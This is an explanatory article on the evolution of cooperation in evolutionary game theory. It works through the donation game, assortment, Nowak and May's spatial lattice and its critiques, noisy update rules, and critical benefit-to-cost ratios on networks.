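# Evolution of cooperation on networks: clusters, communities, unequal interaction rates, and when they are needed

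## Why cooperators lose in a well-mixed population, and two ways this can change

In evolutionary biology, an individual cooperates when it bears a cost and another individual benefits. Vampire bats share blood meals with roost mates, some fish approach a predator to inspect it, and fishing crews limit their catch from a stock they share with other crews. Natural selection does not obviously explain such behaviour, because an individual that accepts help and gives none avoids the cost and should leave more offspring. Evolutionary game theory studies this problem by treating individuals as players in a game, with payoffs that represent how many offspring they have or how often others copy them. Since the early 1990s, much of this work has placed players on networks, where each interacts with only a few neighbours, to test whether that is enough to sustain cooperation. In other models, cooperators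 survive without a network because the resources that players live on are limited, so it remains an open question when population structure is needed.

These models have two types of player. A cooperator always accepts a loss that benefits or spares others, and a defector never does. Neither type remembers or recognises anyone, so nobody can return a favour or punish a cheat.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

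In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R, and if both defect, each gets P. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. These payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, so each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get less when they both defect than when they both cooperate.

The simplest version is the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up c so that the partner receives b, with b greater than c. The numbers in brackets are for b = 3 and c = 1.

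| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | R = b − c (2) | S = −c (−1) |
| Defector earns | T = b (3) | P = 0 (0) |

In both columns the defector earns exactly c more than the cooperator.

### Why cooperators vanish under random mixing

To get from payoffs to evolution one needs a rule for how the two types spread. The standard one is the replicator equation, which Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, derive from a single assumption: a type's growth rate per head equals its own payoff minus the population's average payoff. Write x for the share of cooperators, f(C) and f(D) for the average payoffs of the two types, and f̄ for the average over everyone. Then

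dx/dt = x [f(C) − f̄].

Since f̄ = x f(C) + (1 − x) f(D), this is the same as

dx/dt = x(1 − x) [f(C) − f(D)].

The factor x(1 − x) is positive as long as both types are present, so the sign of the payoff gap determines whether cooperators increase or decline.

Now suppose the population is well mixed, meaning that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Players of both types then meet a cooperator with probability x, so a cooperator earns bx − c on average and a defector earns bx. The difference is −c, and the equation becomes dx/dt = −c x(1 − x), which is negative whenever both types are present. Iyer and Killingback (2020) note in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Assortative Interactions* that cooperators decline to zero from any starting mix of the two types.

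Cooperation declines quickly. With c = 1, a population that starts with 90% cooperators has 77% after one unit of time, 55% after two and about 6% after five. Over the same period, the average payoff, x(b − c), falls from 1.8 to roughly 0.1, so selection lowers nearly everyone's payoff. Raising b would not slow the decline, because defectors receive the larger benefit just as often as cooperators do, and b therefore cancels out of the difference between their payoffs.

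### The assortment condition

The cancellation depends on both types meeting cooperators equally often. Drop that assumption and let p be the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and q the probability that a defector's partner cooperates. A cooperator now earns bp − c and a defector earns bq, so cooperators earn more when

b × (p − q) > c.

The difference p − q is the assortment of the population. *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Bergstrom) defines it as an index for players hardwired to cooperate or defect, and *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation* (Sobkowicz, 2003) gives the payoff gap in this form. For b = 3 and c = 1, assortment must exceed 1/3 for cooperators to earn more than defectors. Under random mixing, p = q = x, so assortment is zero.

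If p is the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates and q is the same chance for a defector, assortment is p − q. Suppose assortment is 0.4 and a fraction x = 0.1 of the population cooperates. Each meeting between a cooperator and a defector involves one of each, so x(1 − p) = (1 − x)q, which gives p = 0.46 and q = 0.06. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, cooperators earn an average of 3 × 0.46 − 1 = 0.38 and defectors earn 3 × 0.06 = 0.18. If assortment drops to 0.3, defectors do better, earning 0.21 while cooperators earn 0.11.

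Iyer and Killingback study the simplest way to generate assortment. With probability r a player meets its own type, and otherwise it meets someone at random. Assortment then equals r whatever the mix of types, and cooperators take over if r > c/b and disappear if r < c/b. The condition r > c/b has the same form as Hamilton's rule, under which helping relatives spreads when relatedness times benefit exceeds cost. But kinship is only one source of assortment. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, argue that the spread of a cooperative trait depends on how much help its carriers receive, whether or not the helpers are relatives, and that the hard biological problem is to find what produces the association between carrying the trait and receiving help.

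Assortment can also change as the population changes. In Bergstrom's model of partner choice, players carry imperfect labels, and those who look like cooperators pair up with each other. When nearly everyone is of one type, the labels do little to sort players, and assortment falls towards zero. Sobkowicz plots an example with b = 10, c = 1 and labels that are right 80% of the time. Solving the condition for x shows that cooperators die out if they start below about 5% of the population, but settle at about 95% if they start above that. The condition therefore has to be checked again as the population's composition changes.

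### Two routes to survival

Two changes can keep cooperators from losing. One is a change in who meets whom, which raises p − q without affecting the payoffs of a meeting. The other is a change in the payoffs themselves, which can work even when p = q.

To see how the second route works, go back to random mixing but keep the four payoffs general. The gap between cooperators and defectors is then

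f(C) − f(D) = x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P).

When cooperators are rare, the second term dominates, so they increase if S is greater than P. *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions* examines this case by adding a cost d to each defector when two meet. Take b = 3 and c = 1 as before, and set d = 1.5. Two defectors who meet now get −1.5 each, which is less than the −1 a cooperator gets against a defector. The gap becomes 0.5 − 1.5x, which is zero at x = 1/3, so the population settles at one third cooperators without any assortment.

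One can object that this replaces the prisoner's dilemma rather than solving it. With S above P, the payoffs are those of the snowdrift game, a milder dilemma in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions* does not call cooperation altruism if it persists without assortment, and compares it to a host's relation with its parasite. The objection seems right when a modeller simply assumes payoffs more favourable to cooperation. It is weaker when the payoffs change with the state of the population or its environment, as they do under the resource limits that Requejo and Camacho model.

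Changing the group size also changes the payoffs. In the public goods game, which Fletcher and Doebeli analyse, each cooperator in a group of N gives up c to add b to a pot, and the whole group shares the pot equally. A cooperator therefore gets b/N back from its own contribution. If groups form at random, cooperators win whenever b/N exceeds c. With b = 3 and c = 1, they win in pairs, where the returned share is 1.5, and lose in groups of four, where it is 0.75. This result depends on how the groups form. If every pair contained exactly one cooperator, the cooperator would earn 0.5 and its partner 1.5, so defectors would win even though b/N exceeds c.

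Each model and experiment discussed below belongs to one of the two routes, depending on which term changes and not on the biological cause, which can be misleading. For example, *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* finds that low population density, which looks like an ecological factor, also makes chance encounters rarer and so widens the difference between p and q.

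### Networks, clusters and update rules

A network consists of nodes, one for each player, and links between them. Players who share a link are neighbours, and a player's degree, written k or d, is its number of neighbours. In a regular network everyone has the same degree. A lattice is a regular grid, and a finite well-mixed population is a network in which everyone is linked to everyone else.

A cluster of cooperators is a group of neighbouring players who all cooperate. It is often confused with the clustering coefficient, which describes only the network and is the share of pairs of a player's neighbours who are also neighbours of each other. On a square grid where each player has four neighbours, no two of those neighbours are linked, so the coefficient is zero. If the four diagonal neighbours are included, 12 of the 28 possible pairs are linked and the coefficient is 0.43. Clusters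 of cooperators can form on either grid. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) explains that clusters help cooperators because those inside benefit from one another, and defectors can exploit only those along the boundary.

Clustered cooperators can earn more than defectors on average but less at the cluster's edge. Suppose 20 players form a ring, so that each has two neighbours, and ten in a row cooperate. With b = 3 and c = 1 still, and each player's payoff averaged over its two meetings, p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, so assortment is 0.8, far above the required 1/3. Cooperators earn 1.7 on average and defectors 0.3. At the edge of the cluster, however, the last cooperator earns 0.5 while the defector beside it earns 1.5. Whether the cluster grows therefore depends on who competes with whom. This is set by the update rule, which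 determines whose strategy the next player inherits or copies.

Under birth-death updating, one player from the whole population reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Cooperators inside the cluster reproduce most often, but their offspring only replace other cooperators. The border moves when a player at the edge reproduces across it. The defector there has a payoff of 1.5 and the cooperator only 0.5, so the defector is more likely to reproduce and the cluster tends to shrink.

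Death-birth updating reverses the order. A random player dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness. If the defector at the edge dies, the last cooperator, with 0.5, competes with a defector further out, with 0. If the last cooperator dies, a cooperator from inside the cluster, with 2, competes with the defector at the edge, with 1.5. The cooperator has the better odds in both cases, so the cluster tends to grow.

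These two cases differ only in the order of birth and death. This order also matters on regular networks other than rings. Allen and Nowak (2014) report in *Games on graphs* that birth-death updating never favours cooperation in the donation game on regular networks, while death-birth updating can. Their survey also covers pairwise comparison and imitation. In pairwise comparison, a random player looks at one neighbour and is more likely to adopt its strategy the better that neighbour has done. Imitation resembles death-birth updating, except that the player's present strategy also competes. Nowak and May's lattice uses another rule, under which everyone copies the best scorer nearby. The assortment condition compares average earnings across a whole population, so it can't predict anything on a network without an update rule.

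Most exact results also assume weak selection, meaning that game payoffs change reproductive success only slightly. Allen and Nowak write fitness as approximately 1 + δ × payoff, with δ small. With δ = 0.01, the inside cooperator and the edge defector competing for a dead cooperator's place have fitness 1.02 and 1.015, so the cooperator wins 50.1% of the time. The usual justification is that any one game is a small part of an individual's life. The assumption also helps mathematically, since *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) gives a formula that holds on any network when selection is weak. The formula may not apply when payoffs have a large effect on reproductive success.

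### What counts as success

"Cooperation succeeds" has at least four meanings in this literature. The weakest is that cooperators coexist with defectors, like the one third who persist when mutual defection harms both players. A second is that cooperators invade when rare, so that a few of them increase in a population of defectors. Cooperators can coexist with defectors without being able to invade. In Bergstrom's model with labelled players, the two coexist with cooperators at 95% of the population, but cooperators could not have reached that share starting from a handful.

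The other two meanings apply to finite populations. The replicator equation treats each type's share as continuous, which strictly requires an infinite population. In a finite population, chance affects the outcome, and without mutation one type eventually takes over. The fixation probability is the chance that a single mutant's descendants take over the population. For a neutral mutant, whose type doesn't affect fitness, this probability is on average 1/N in a population of N, or 1% among 100 players. Cooperation succeeds in the third sense if a lone cooperator among defectors has a fixation probability above 1/N. It succeeds in the fourth sense if a lone cooperator among defectors is more likely to fix than a lone defector among cooperators.

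Suppose that in a population of 100, a single cooperator has a 0.8% chance of taking over and a single defector has a 0.5% chance, as can happen when each type does badly while rare. Cooperation then does worse than a neutral mutant, whose chance is 1%, but better than defection. In a game where each type does well while rare, the chances might be 1.5% and 2%, so cooperation does better than a neutral mutant but worse than defection. For the donation game under weak selection, the two tests agree because switching from defection to cooperation has the same effects on payoffs whatever everyone else does.

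That agreement lets us summarise a structure by one number, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio, above which selection favours cooperation. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) derives this ratio by the now-standard method. Under weak selection, the fixation probability is its neutral value plus (δ/N)(bΦ_b − cΦ_c), where Φ_b and Φ_c measure how the structure spreads benefits and costs. If Φ_b is positive, the critical ratio is Φ_c/Φ_b, the value of b/c at which the added term is zero.

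A low ratio is good for cooperators, but the ratio alone does not fully rank structures. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) compares two networks of 50 players and finds that the one with the higher ratio can still give cooperators the better chance of taking over. The ratio is also a poor guide to how large that chance is. Among 100 players under weak selection, a lone cooperator that selection favours may take over only 1.01% of the time.

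## Clusters on a lattice: the model of Nowak and May

In 1992 the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and the ecologist Robert May published a model in *Nature* in which cooperators survive without memory, kinship or any choice of partner. Players occupy a square grid and play only with their neighbors, so the model changes who meets whom but not the payoffs of each meeting. Researchers have since varied nearly all of the model's assumptions and found that the survival of cooperators depends heavily on some of them.

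### The rules

Each cell of the grid holds one player, whose neighbours are the players in the eight surrounding cells. Each player is a cooperator or a defector and plays one round with every neighbour. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets b and the cooperator gets 0. All players then update at the same time, each adopting the strategy of the neighbour with the highest total score, or keeping its own if no neighbour did better. Nothing is random after the starting arrangement. As Nowak explains in *Spatial Games* (2006), a player's next strategy depends on 25 cells, because the neighbours' scores depend on their own neighbours.

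Here b is the payoff a defector gets from a cooperator, divided by the payoff a cooperator gets from another cooperator. This differs from its meaning in the donation game. With b = 1.5, a defector gets 1.5 times as much from a cooperator as another cooperator would.

The game is also milder than the donation game, because a player gets 0 from a defector whether it cooperates or defects. This puts the game on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. In a well-mixed population where a share x cooperates, cooperators earn x(b − 1) less than defectors, so they would still die out. But this gap shrinks as cooperators become rare, while in the donation game it stays at c.

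In one version of the model, each player also plays a round with itself, which adds 1 to a cooperator's score and nothing to a defector's. In *Necessity and Chance*, the text of a 1994 lecture, May calls self-interaction reasonable if each cell stands for an organised group that holds a territory. Nowak and May's best-known pictures come from this version, but the arithmetic is easier to follow without self-interaction.

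### A block of nine cooperators

A lone cooperator among defectors scores 0, while each of its neighbours exploits it and scores b, so the cooperator switches to defection at the next step. It also switches if players interact with themselves, because self-interaction raises its score only to 1, which is less than b.

Nine cooperators in a 3×3 block do better. The grid below shows their scores and those of the ring of defectors around them. Plain numbers are cooperators' scores, and multiples of b are defectors' scores.

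| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 2b | 3b | 2b | b |
| 2b | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2b |
| 3b | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3b |
| 2b | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2b |
| b | 2b | 3b | 2b | b |

The central player has eight cooperating neighbours and scores 8, the players in the middle of each side score 5, and the corners score 3. The highest-scoring defectors are next to the middle of a side, where they have three cooperating neighbours and score 3b.

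Twelve of the sixteen defectors in the ring touch a cooperator that scores 5, and the highest score among them and their defecting neighbours is 3b. They switch to cooperation if 5 > 3b, or b < 5/3. The four defectors at the corners of the ring touch only a corner cooperator, which scores 3, and defectors that score 2b, so they switch if b < 3/2. If b is below 3/2, the block grows in all directions into a 5×5 square. If b is between 3/2 and 5/3, it grows only along its sides, into a 5×5 square without its corners, and then keeps growing.

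When b is above 5/3, no defector switches, but the block survives as long as b < 8/3, because each outer cooperator touches the centre, whose score of 8 is then higher than 3b. At b = 1.7, for example, a corner cooperator scores 3 and a defector next to it scores 5.1, but the corner doesn't switch because its highest-scoring neighbour is the centre. Above 8/3, the eight outer cooperators switch, and the centre, now alone, switches one step later.

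Smaller groups are less robust. In a 2×2 block, each cooperator scores 3 and touches a defector that scores 2b, so the block grows if b is below 3/2 and vanishes if b is above it. Some irregular shapes still do well. Nowak describes a "walker", a group of ten cooperators that travels across a field of defectors when b is between 3/2 and 5/3. If two walkers collide, cooperation can spread from the point of collision through the whole grid.

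### Blocks of defectors and the regime of endless change

A single defector among cooperators scores 8b, more than anyone nearby, so all eight neighbours copy it. In the resulting 3×3 block of defectors, the original defector, now at the centre, scores 0, the sides score 3b and the corners 5b. The cooperators directly around the block score 5, 6 or 7, but those in the second row out still score 8. The block therefore grows only if 5b > 8, or b > 8/5. If b is between 7/5 and 8/5, the block stays the same. If b is below 7/5, it shrinks back to a single defector, which then expands again, in a cycle of two or three steps.

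Blocks of both types grow when b is in the narrow range between 8/5 and 5/3. Along a straight border, cooperators in the front row score 5 and the defectors facing them score 3b, so the cooperators advance. At the corner of a defectors' territory, 5b exceeds 8, so the defectors advance. Neither type can eliminate the other. Clusters of cooperators grow, collide, break up and form again, and Nowak reports that their share of a large grid settles at about 0.30 from most starting arrangements. Outside this range, the final share depends on the starting arrangement.

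Self-interaction moves these limits, because every cooperator's score in the calculation rises by 1.

| | Without self-interaction | With self-interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 block of cooperators grows in all directions | b < 3/2 | b < 2 |
| It grows at least along its sides | b < 5/3 | b < 2 |
| It survives | b < 8/3 | b < 3 |
| 3×3 block of defectors grows | b > 8/5 | b > 9/5 |
| Endless change | 8/5 < b < 5/3 | 9/5 < b < 2 |
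| Steady share of cooperators | about 0.30 | about 0.32 |

The window for endless change is three times as wide with self-interaction as without it. The window also depends on the number of neighbours. With four neighbours and no self-interaction, Nowak puts it between 4/3 and 3/2.

May gives a rough derivation of the 0.32. Start with one defector in an endless field of cooperators. At every generation t that is a power of 2, the defectors' territory is a square 2t + 1 cells wide. Between t and 2t its corners advance while cooperators eat into its sides. After i further steps the territory is 2t + 1 + 2i cells wide and contains roughly 4(2i)(2t + 1 − 2i) cooperators. Dividing by the area, writing s for i/t and averaging over s gives, for large t,

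4 ∫₀¹ s(1 − s)/(1 + s)² ds = 12 ln 2 − 8 ≈ 0.318.

The calculation assumes a symmetrical pattern. May admits to not knowing why it also fits the irregular patterns that grow from random starts.

The regime is chaotic in a limited sense, since one can predict how many players will cooperate but not which ones. Alfaro and Sanjuán (2024), in *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games*, took two copies of a random grid that differed in a single player and counted the cells in which they later disagreed. For b between 1.8 and 2, with self-interaction, the disagreement spread until the copies were about as different as two unrelated grids, but the share of cooperators was the same in both. For other values of b, the disagreement stayed at or near zero. On a 999×999 grid, Alfaro and Sanjuán also found clusters of roughly one size and no repetition at different scales,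 so they reject Nowak and May's description of the symmetrical patterns as fractal.

### The objection to simultaneous switching

In 1993 Huberman and Glance argued in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* that the result came from updating every player on the grid at the same time. People and animals in social systems rarely all act at once, and they often act on late or wrong information, so Huberman and Glance concluded that a simulation should let at most one player switch at any instant.

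Huberman and Glance placed one defector in the middle of a 99×99 grid of cooperators, where each player also played against itself. When all players switched strategies at the same time, they got the same symmetrical pattern that Nowak and May had published. When players switched one at a time, at the same average rate, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations. Huberman and Glance report that this happened whenever the starting grid contained at least one defector. They also found that when players responded to out-of-date scores, longer delays left more cooperators.

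The scores along a long straight border between cooperators and defectors suggest why the order of switching matters so much. With b = 1.85 and self-interaction, the cooperators in the front row score 6 and the defectors facing them score 5.55. If everyone switches together, the entire front row of defectors becomes cooperators and the border stays straight. If only one of them switches, the defectors on either side of it can exploit four cooperators instead of three, and score 7.4. The best cooperators nearby score 7, so the player that switched goes back to defecting the next time it updates, and the border stalls. Defectors at the corners of their own territory can still advance, because they score 9.25 and the best cooperators nearby score 9.

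Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 with simulations that dropped several of the original assumptions. They placed players at random instead of on a grid, made a high score increase a player's chance of being copied rather than guarantee it, and updated players continuously instead of all at once. According to May's summary, cooperators and defectors still coexisted over a wide range of b, although the symmetrical patterns disappeared. May also rejects the view that continuous time is always right in biology, and Huberman and Glance themselves accept that seasons can synchronise reproduction.

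The two sides were largely right about different values of b. Huberman and Glance reproduced a pattern that occurs when b is between 1.8 and 2, where cooperators depend on straight borders. Cooperators depend less on straight borders when b is lower. Nowak gives an example without self-interaction at b = 1.59, just below the point where blocks of defectors start to grow. In this example, a 3×3 block of cooperators spreads through a field of defectors even though players update one at a time.

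Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) tested both ends of the range in *Robustness and fragility*, a chapter of *Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. Their baseline was an 81×81 grid with self-interaction and b = 1.85, on which about 32% of players cooperate. They then changed one assumption at a time:

- When players chose at random 4% of the time, cooperation fell to about 15%. At 5% it fell to about 3%, nearly all of it from the random choices themselves.
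- Without self-interaction, cooperation did not emerge. The block thresholds predict this, since 1.85 is above 5/3.
- With one-at-a-time switching, cooperation disappeared completely.
- When two defectors got 0.1 each instead of 0, cooperation again failed to emerge.

The last change is small, but it turns the game into a true prisoner's dilemma. A defector on a straight border plays five other defectors and itself, which adds 0.6 to its 5.55. Its total of 6.15 exceeds the 6 earned by the cooperators it faces, so they cannot advance. May had written that a positive payoff for mutual defection would not change the findings as long as it was well below 1. By the same arithmetic, at b = 1.85, cooperators stop advancing once that payoff exceeds 0.075.

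At b = 1.3, by contrast, more than half of the players still cooperated in the long run when Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm made all four changes together, with 5% random choices. This is good evidence that clusters can protect cooperators without simultaneous switching, at least while the temptation to defect is modest and players copy the best scorer they can see.

### Noisy copying and a narrower range

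Copying the best scorer is a demanding rule, because a player has to rank all its neighbours correctly. In 1998 Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, asked less of the players. A randomly chosen player looks at one random neighbour and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−(neighbour's score − own score)/K]).

K measures the noise in copying. If a neighbour's payoff is 0.1 higher than the player's, the player copies that neighbour 73% of the time at K = 0.1 and 55% of the time at K = 0.5. A player sometimes copies a neighbour that did worse.

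Szabó and Tőke kept self-interaction. With eight neighbours, cooperators died out before b reached 1.4 at all three noise levels they tried, whereas under Nowak and May's rule cooperators keep spreading up to b = 2. The difference is again that random copying breaks up the straight border. With four neighbours, cooperators survived at higher values of b, up to 1.847 at K = 0.1 and 1.664 at K = 0.5.

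Near these limits, the surviving cooperators form small colonies that drift, split, merge and sometimes vanish. The share of cooperators falls smoothly to zero as b rises, following the same power law as an epidemic that can barely sustain itself.

Noise can also hurt defectors. Isolated defectors persist under the original rule for any b above 1, but under noisy copying small groups of defectors wander across the grid and can merge or disappear when they meet. With four neighbours and K = 0.5, defectors died out when b was below about 1.27.

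Much of the remaining range of b in which cooperators survive depends on self-interaction. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, by Szabó and Fáth, reviews similar simulations without it, in which cooperators vanish at b = 1.073 with four neighbours and K = 0.4. That noise level lies between the two that Szabó and Tőke tried with four neighbours, so noise cannot account for most of the drop in the threshold.

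| Neighbours | Self-interaction | Copying rule | Cooperators stop growing or die out at | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | yes | best scorer, simultaneous | b = 2 | May |
| 8 | no | best scorer, simultaneous | b = 1.67 | Nowak |
| 8 | yes | noisy, one at a time | b below 1.4 | Szabó and Tőke |
| 4 | yes | noisy, one at a time (K = 0.1) | b = 1.85 | Szabó and Tőke |
| 4 | yes | noisy, one at a time (K = 0.5) | b = 1.66 | Szabó and Tőke |
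| 4 | no | noisy, one at a time (K = 0.4) | b = 1.07 | Szabó and Fáth |

In the last row, cooperators disappear once the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is about 7% higher than the payoff for cooperating with one. This happens even in the mild game, where a player loses nothing by cooperating with a defector.

Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, used the donation game itself, again with four neighbours, no self-interaction and noisy copying. At K = 0.1, cooperators survived only if c/(b − c) was below 0.0211, where b and c are now the benefit and cost of helping, so the benefit had to be more than 48 times the cost. The required ratio is far lower under other update rules. Under death-birth updating with weak selection, the condition is roughly b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbours, here 4. Cooperators struggle at K = 0.1 partly because there is too little noise.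 Szabó and Fáth report that in the mild game on the same grid, the range of b in which cooperators survive is widest at an intermediate noise level and shrinks to nothing when noise is very small or very large.

Whether cooperators need noise to survive depends on how the network's triangles fit together. In Szabó and Fáth's review, cooperators survive at vanishing noise on the grid with eight neighbours and on the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that meet at their corners. They die out on the square grid with four neighbours, which has no triangles. The clustering coefficient does not explain the difference. A network of fully linked groups of four players, with single links between groups, has a clustering coefficient of 0.5, against 0.33 for the kagome lattice, yet cooperators die out on it as noise vanishes. Szabó and Fáth conjecture that triangles have to overlap across the whole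 network, so that cooperation can spread from one to the next.

### Which clusters survive

The block calculations show which clusters can survive, but not how often they form. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, counted them in simulations of Nowak and May's rule without self-interaction. The players occupied a 100×100 grid whose edges wrap around, and half of them started as cooperators. Segovia-Martin ran each setting 1,000 times for about 100 generations and used a program to classify every connected group of cooperators by shape. A second set of runs used a random network of the same size, in which each player again had eight neighbours, but linked regardless of distance.

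| b | Share of cooperators, lattice | Share of cooperators, random network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 1.45 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 1.55 | 0.88 | 0.003 |
| 1.60 | 0.43 | 0.002 |
| 1.65 | 0.21 | 0.003 |
| 1.67 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| 1.80 | 0.00005 | 0.004 |
| 2.00 | 0.000008 | 0.0003 |

On the lattice, cooperation persists up to b = 1.55 and then collapses. The figure for b = 1.60 needs some care because this value is exactly the 8/5 threshold, where a defector's payoff of 5b equals a cooperator's payoff of 8. The stated rule does not specify which of the two a neighbour copies when they tie.

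The average of 0.21 at b = 1.65 seems to conflict with the steady share of 0.30 that Nowak reports for the same value. Segovia-Martin gives a standard deviation of 0.14 between runs, which is what one would get if about 30% of runs had lost all their cooperators and the rest had settled near 0.30. If so, the two results agree for grids on which cooperators survive the first few generations, and the average is lower because it includes grids on which they do not.

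Segovia-Martin calls the collapse kinetic, meaning that it happens because too few viable clusters form, not because the sturdiest clusters become unstable. Below b = 1.60, cooperation spreads mostly from large irregular groups of cooperators. From about 1.60, these groups stop growing or break up, while 3×3 and 3×4 rectangles can still expand. Segovia-Martin estimates that the number of clusters able to start a spread falls about a hundredfold.

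This explains the drop from 0.88 to 0.21 well. It explains the final drop, from 0.21 to 0.0002, less completely. That drop occurs exactly where b passes 5/3 and the rectangles stop growing. They remain stable, as the block calculation predicts, but because they cannot grow, cooperators occupy almost none of the grid. At b = 1.67, every surviving cluster was a filled rectangle at least three cells wide, and there was about one for every four or five runs. At b = 2, there were eight in 1,000 runs.

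Such rectangles are rare, even though a grid of this size starts with about 20 places where cooperators fill a 3×3 square if half the players cooperate at random. Most of these blocks fail because there are other cooperators nearby. A defector that touches three members of the block and two other cooperators scores 5b, or 8.35 at b = 1.67, which is more than the 8 scored by the cooperator at the block's centre. The block survives only if there are almost no other cooperators around it in the first few generations.

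On the random network the decline starts much earlier, just above b = 1.10. This network has no straight borders along which cooperators can advance. Cooperators typically survive in stars, which consist of a hub and its eight neighbours, all cooperating. The hub scores 8, and its neighbours copy it even though most of them score only 1. A defector outside the star is usually linked to just one of its members and scores b, so a completed star would be safe up to b = 8.

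A star is hard to complete. If a hub has m cooperating neighbours and one of its other neighbours is a defector that also touches a stray cooperator, that defector scores 2b and switches only if m > 2b. Three cooperating neighbours are therefore not enough once b reaches 1.5. Completed stars do not spread either, because the defectors outside them never touch the hub. They are still less rare than rectangles. When b is above 5/3, the random network keeps at least 18 times as many cooperators as the lattice, though never more than about 0.4% of the population.

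Over most of the range in which cooperation is common, cooperators do better on the lattice than on the random network. Hauert and Szabó found the opposite with four neighbours and noisy copying: cooperators did clearly better on random regular networks than on the square grid. The two studies differ in degree, payoffs and copying rule, so comparing them does not show which difference is responsible. Szabó and Fáth's review isolates the effect of noise by keeping four neighbours and the same game throughout. Cooperators survive best on random regular networks with few short loops when noise is high, and on random networks built from triangles that share single corners when it is low.

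## Fixed networks: how large the benefit must be

On Nowak and May's lattice, nearly every change of assumptions requires a new simulation. Under weak selection, researchers can calculate the critical benefit-to-cost ratio for any fixed network. Most of these calculations use the donation game, so b and c are again the benefit and cost of helping.

### The rule b/c > k

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues studied death-birth updating on networks where every player has k neighbours (*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, 2006). A cooperator gives each neighbour a benefit b, at a cost c to itself per neighbour. They found that selection favours cooperation if b/c > k, when selection is weak and the population is much larger than k. The benefit must therefore exceed twice the cost on a ring, and four times the cost on a square grid where each player has four neighbours.

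To see where the rule comes from, suppose a player has died, and a cooperator and a defector next to the empty place compete for it. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. The dead player gave both the same benefit, if any, so any difference in the benefits they receive depends on how many of their other neighbours cooperate. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculate that under weak selection the cooperator has, on average, exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. That neighbour adds b to the cooperator's payoff, while helping all k neighbours subtracts ck, so the cooperator is ahead if b > ck. Under imitation, a similar calculation gives b/c > k + 2.

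Fewer neighbours help because a cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than its competitor whatever the value of k, but its costs grow with k. With b = 5 and c = 1, a cooperator's payoff is 1 higher than its competitor's if it has four neighbours and 3 lower if it has eight. One can also read the rule as the assortment condition b(p − q) > c, applied only to players competing for the same place. One extra cooperator among k neighbours makes p − q equal to 1/k, which Ohtsuki and colleagues compare to relatedness in Hamilton's rule.

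The rule was derived using pair approximation, which tracks the types of neighbouring pairs and ignores larger patterns. According to Allen and Nowak, this method is generally inexact, but exact methods later confirmed the rule. Ohtsuki and colleagues ran a million simulations for each setting, on networks of 100 and 500 players with an average of 2 to 10 neighbours. In these simulations, b/c had to be somewhat higher than k, especially in the smaller population and on networks where some players had many more neighbours than others.

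### Tracing ancestry backwards

*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* replaces the approximation with an exact calculation. Under death-birth updating without selection, each new player is the offspring of a random neighbour of the place it fills, so its ancestry traced back in time is a random walk on the network. The ancestries of two players meet at their most recent common ancestor, and the longer this takes, the more time they spend as different types. Under weak selection, these meeting times are all one needs to know about the network.

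Let tₙ be the expected number of steps until two lineages meet, if they start at the two ends of a random walk of n steps and only one of them moves at a time. Let T be the expected time until one type has taken over. Two players whose lineages take a time t to meet have the same type for a time T − t. A cooperator competes for empty places with players two steps away, so selection favours cooperation if a cooperator earns more than they do:

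−cT + b(T − t₁) > −c(T − t₂) + b(T − t₃).

On the left, the cooperator pays c all the time and receives b whenever its neighbour is also a cooperator. On the right, a player two steps away pays c whenever it cooperates. It receives b whenever its own neighbour does, and that neighbour is three steps from the original cooperator. T cancels, and the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is

(b/c)* = t₂ / (t₃ − t₁).

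On a regular network, two lineages that wander independently over N sites share a site 1/N of the time, so they meet once every N steps on average. The first step after a meeting puts them on neighbouring sites, so t₁ = N − 1. One more step by either lineage puts them at the ends of a two-step walk, so t₂ = N − 2.

The third time needs a correction. A two-step walk returns to its start with probability 1/k, in which case the lineages have already met and contribute zero to t₂. If they moved on anyway, they would need another N steps to meet again. Letting one lineage move in every case therefore adds N/k to the average, so 1 + t₃ = t₂ + N/k, or t₃ = N + N/k − 3. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, derive the same three values from a general recurrence. Substituting them gives

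(b/c)* = (N − 2) / (N/k − 2).

| Neighbours k | Critical ratio, N = 100 | Critical ratio, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 9.33 | 8.01 |
| 20 | 32.7 | 20.1 |
| 49 | 2,401 | 49.5 |
| 50 | none | 50.5 |

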